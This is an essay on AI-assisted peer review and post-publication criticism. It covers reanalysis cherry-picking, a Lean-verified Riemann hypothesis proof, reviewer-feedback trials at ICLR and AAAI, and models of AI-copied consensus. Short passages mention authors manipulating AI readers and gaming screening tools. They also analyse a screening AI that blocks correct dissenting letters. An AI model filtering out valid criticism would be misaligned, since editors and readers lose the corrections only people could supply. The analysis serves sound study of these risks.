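PubPeer recommends the Collection of Open Science Integrity Guides (COSIG), a free set of tutorials, to people who don't know how to check a paper. Richardson (2025), one of its developers, described 27 guides, and the Open Access Tracking Project's *COSIG* (2026) lists 35. Richardson notes that several of the most prolific post-publication reviewers are non-scientists, or retired scientists working outside their old field. Guides like these could help people without scientific training, such as a bookkeeper who notices that a table adds up to 108%.

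A good comment also has to reach the journal. Rockefeller University Press' *PubPeer workflow* includes a template email for asking authors who have replied on PubPeer for further information or context. A routine like this would help at journals whose editors don't know about the comments.

### Shared data and short reanalyses

According to PubPeer, settling many issues would require the original data, which are usually unavailable. When authors share their data and code, a critic can attach a short reanalysis. In the earlier example of a trial with missing data for 12 patients, the critic could do the ten-minute recalculation before writing a letter, and might find no reason to write one.

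A reanalysis can mislead if the critic tries many and reports only the most damaging. Suppose each alternative analysis has a 5% chance of making a sound result look doubtful. If a critic tries 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

An LLM can run dozens of analyses of the same data in an afternoon, and a critic could report only the one that undermines the paper. An editor can therefore ask for a script that first reproduces the published number and then makes one change. The critic should explain the change and list the other analyses they tried. Running the script takes minutes, and any dispute is then about whether the change was reasonable.

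### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

Mathematics has the most decisive check of any field. In the programming language Lean, authors write a proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge had found with the company's LLM, Claude, was about 17 million lines long and came without a readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages an hour and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need more than twelve years to read that many pages.

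The proof was certified within a day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean's shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, describe four checks:

- **The statement is right.** Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's.
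- **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check run on computers at the University of Waterloo. It finished on 21 November with no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

Computers did nearly all of this work. People had to judge whether a short formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and they had done that before the proof existed. Anyone who now claims the proof is wrong has to say which of the four checks failed, so even a thousand emails making that claim would be easy to handle.

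A proof in ordinary prose doesn't have this protection. Torres reports that Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day, and that readers using AI reported problems in it within hours. An expert has to assess each claimed problem, and refuting them all would still not show that the proof is correct.

Understanding the Lean proof takes much longer than verifying it. Rubinstein's readable guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. A critic might fairly complain that the proof explains little, and a proof checker cannot test that complaint.

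### Fields with no decisive check

Lean can verify a derivation but not whether its assumptions hold in the real world. Maier gives the example of a letter with correct equations and a false assumption about the study, and Lean would have accepted the letter's mathematics.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, offer a way to compare fields:

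effective cost of a check = cost of the check / how decisive it is,

where decisiveness is at most 1. Suppose checking a proof takes 100 hours and settles the question completely. Its effective cost is 100 hours. Rerunning a simulation might take only 5 hours, but if the simulation represents reality poorly, its decisiveness could be 0.02 and its effective cost 250 hours. You and colleagues expect this problem in mature engineering fields that depend on simulators.

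Much of medicine, ecology and social science is in a similar position. A reanalysis can show whether the published numbers follow from the data, but showing whether the effect is real usually takes a new study. Nobody can repeat a malaria trial in 84 clusters to answer a letter. In history and in research based on interviews, informed people can read the same sources and still disagree. The four-part format can show exactly where the two sides differ, but the entry under "what would settle it" may have to be that nothing available now would.

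### AI advice to reviewers at ICLR 2025

AI could also help the people who write and screen criticism. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this on 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025. They randomly selected half the reviews for advice from an AI system. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system pointed out vague comments, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the advice, and the reviewer could ignore it. The system cost about 50 cents per review.

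Of the reviewers who received advice, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. In a blind comparison of 100 original and revised reviews, two AI researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the sample came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The revised reviews also tended to be longer, and the padding trial at NeurIPS showed that length alone raises ratings.

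Some of the changes were clear improvements. One reviewer had objected that three theorems rested on a strong assumption. After the advice, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that went beyond that assumption and asked the authors to discuss how hard it would be to do the same. Another had asked how the method performed on the LLM Llama. The system replied that the paper seemed to report this in a table, and the reviewer asked about a newer version of Llama instead. The new question was more specific, but answering it could require another experiment.

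The researchers designed the system not to suggest new ideas for a review. But a third reviewer, who had complained about a "limited application focus", copied in two questions that the system had offered as examples. This is a small case of the problem with using an LLM to polish a review, which is that the LLM's points can become the reviewer's.

The advice did not reduce the work of responding. Authors' replies to reviews in the advice group averaged 855 words instead of 807, an increase of 6%, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues see this as greater engagement, and ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* also gives better discussion as the aim. The longer discussion may be worth the time, but nobody measured whether the criticisms became more accurate. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly. Catching misunderstandings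 would probably save authors the most time, but the system rarely pointed them out because each such comment required certainty and a quotation from the paper.

A later trial came closer to sorting comments. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a tool that flags comments that are hard to act on, unspecific, unverifiable or unhelpful. Reviewers for language-technology conferences can paste in their listed weaknesses and then edit them. In the March round, the tool flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The revised reviews scored better, but only on the tool's own measure, and there was no control group.

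Since May, REVAS has also checked reviews for ten common reviewing shortcuts. One is treating a paper's stated limitations as weaknesses, which was the main fault of the PRiMER letter, so a similar tool might help journals. But REVAS takes only the review as input, not the paper, so it can't check whether a comment is true.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The AAAI-26 conference published an AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that their system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for less than $1 each. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI reviews were clearly labeled and gave no score or recommendation.

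In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated them 0.67 higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. But they judged AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Among reviewers and the people who oversee them, about half thought the AI review had missed points a human would have caught, and only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

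Some respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long and made extra work. If three people per review spent ten minutes each, the total was about 11,500 hours on text that took less than a day to generate. An AI review adds to the criticism people have to check unless it replaces some of their work, and the AI reviews at AAAI-26 replaced no reviewers.

Better evidence should come from an experiment by NeurIPS (2026) that randomly assigns reviewers to work without an LLM, with an open-ended one, or with one that gives structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details — Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a study of the reviews' factual accuracy as well as their usefulness. All of these projects concern conference papers, so they can't show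 how well AI would sort letters to a medical journal.

### Evidence instead of scores

You and colleagues argue that AI should produce evidence that other people can check, and should not imitate reviewers or predict their scores. In their model, reviewers who have time to verify a paper score it at its true value. Those who don't have time rely on superficial signals, which adds random error. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

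1 / √(1 + (1 − share of papers verified)² × noise),

where noise is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the papers' true values. If noise is 4 and reviewers verify a quarter of papers, the correlation is 0.55. If AI makes checks easier and reviewers can verify half, it rises to 0.71. An AI that predicts reviewers' scores leaves the share verified unchanged and learns to repeat their errors.

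They suggest four kinds of evidence:

- a map linking each main claim to the passage, table or file that supports it;
- quick tests that run the code and look for common faults;
- repeated runs that show how much a result depends on chance;
- stress tests under changed conditions, or a search for counterexamples.

Suppose a paper reports a gain of half a percentage point on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. An AI that imitates reviewers might praise the paper's novelty and ask for more citations. Under the proposal, the AI would instead repeat the training with different random starting points and publish the commands and logs. If the gain disappears in most runs, the authors can see why and rerun the test themselves.

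This theoretical argument assumes that verification always reveals the truth. It is strongest in computing, where a rerun is quick and fairly decisive, but the principle also applies to vague complaints in other fields, such as "not novel enough". *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the 20 most relevant earlier papers and compares a submission's claimed contributions with them. On 182 ICLR submissions, its conclusions agreed with those of human reviewers 75% of the time. This figure is weak evidence, because GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, prepared the human ones for comparison and judged the agreement. The list of earlier papers is more useful, since an editor can open the closest one and compare it with the submission.

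Critics will be able to use the same tools as editors. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, argues that once authors have the tool that screens their papers, they can fix what it detects without improving the work. Letter writers could likewise revise a letter until the tool no longer flagged it as vague. Gaming does less harm when a false criticism is unlikely to pass the check. It is easier to make a false complaint sound specific than to get an unrigged script to produce a number the data don't support. Authors can also try to manipulate AI readers, so an editor should not accept an AI's verdict without seeing the evidence.

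### When many papers share an AI's error

Fourie cites work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that an AI report can make every referee more accurate and still leave the editor less informed, because all the referees then make the same mistakes. Kuhle's objection to arXiv's rule is based on a calculation of when the same thing happens across a whole literature.

Suppose many papers address a question with two possible answers, and an AI summary reports the majority view. A share s of the papers copy the answer of one AI. The authors of the others work carefully and independently, and each is right with probability q, which is more than one half. If the AI is right, the majority is right too. If it is wrong, only careful papers can be right, and they make up (1 − s) × q of the literature. The summary is then correct only if

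(1 − s) × q > 1/2, which means s < 1 − 1/(2q).

If careful authors are right 80% of the time, most papers are wrong once the share copying a wrong answer passes the threshold of 1 − 1/1.6 = 0.375. If 300 of a thousand papers copy a wrong answer, 560 of the 700 careful papers are right, so most papers are still right. If 400 copy it, 480 papers are right and 520 are wrong, and everyone who asks for a summary gets the same wrong answer. Adding more papers in the same proportions doesn't help.

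A summary could give less weight to papers that copy the AI. If 60% of papers copy it, each must count for less than 0.4 of a careful paper. But somebody would first have to identify those papers, and a detector of AI-written text would also flag careful papers with polished English. A second AI helps only partly. Kuhle cites Kim, Garg and colleagues' evaluation of more than 350 LLMs, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard.

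### An AI that filters dissent

The threshold falls if an AI also decides which papers get published. Suppose it accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer but only a share r of those that disagree. When the AI is wrong, the accepted papers that are right number (1 − s) × q × r for each paper submitted. The wrong ones number s + (1 − s) × (1 − q). The right answer stays in the majority only if

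(1 − s) × q × r > s + (1 − s) × (1 − q), which means s < 1 − 1/(q × (1 + r)).

With q at 0.8, the thresholds are:

| Share of dissenting papers accepted | Largest share of papers that can copy the AI |
|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 0% |

If the AI accepts fewer than a quarter of dissenting papers, its wrong answer dominates the published literature even when nobody copies it. To fix this, Kuhle proposes basing summaries on unrefereed preprints, which restores the threshold of 37.5%.

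The danger is greater for criticism, because critical letters nearly always dispute something in print, and the AI may have learned the disputed claim from the same literature. Suppose a journal receives 100 letters that contradict claims its screening AI treats as true, and 30 of the letters are correct. If the AI passes a quarter of such letters regardless of their evidence, the editor sees about 8 of the 30. The AI readily passes letters about errors it can already identify, which the editor could have found by asking it, but it blocks many of the corrections that only a person could have supplied.

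Kuhle assumes that a dissenting paper's chance of acceptance doesn't depend on whether it is right. An AI that responds to good evidence would do less harm. Newer models may well respond to it, but none of the trials above measured whether they do. Until someone tests this, it seems safer to have the AI check whether a letter's quotations are real and its calculations work, and let the editor judge whether its conclusion is plausible.

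An editor can also read a random sample of the letters the AI rejects. If the AI rejects 200 letters a year and 10 of them are good, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one good letter. At 20 minutes each, reading the sample takes less than seven hours.
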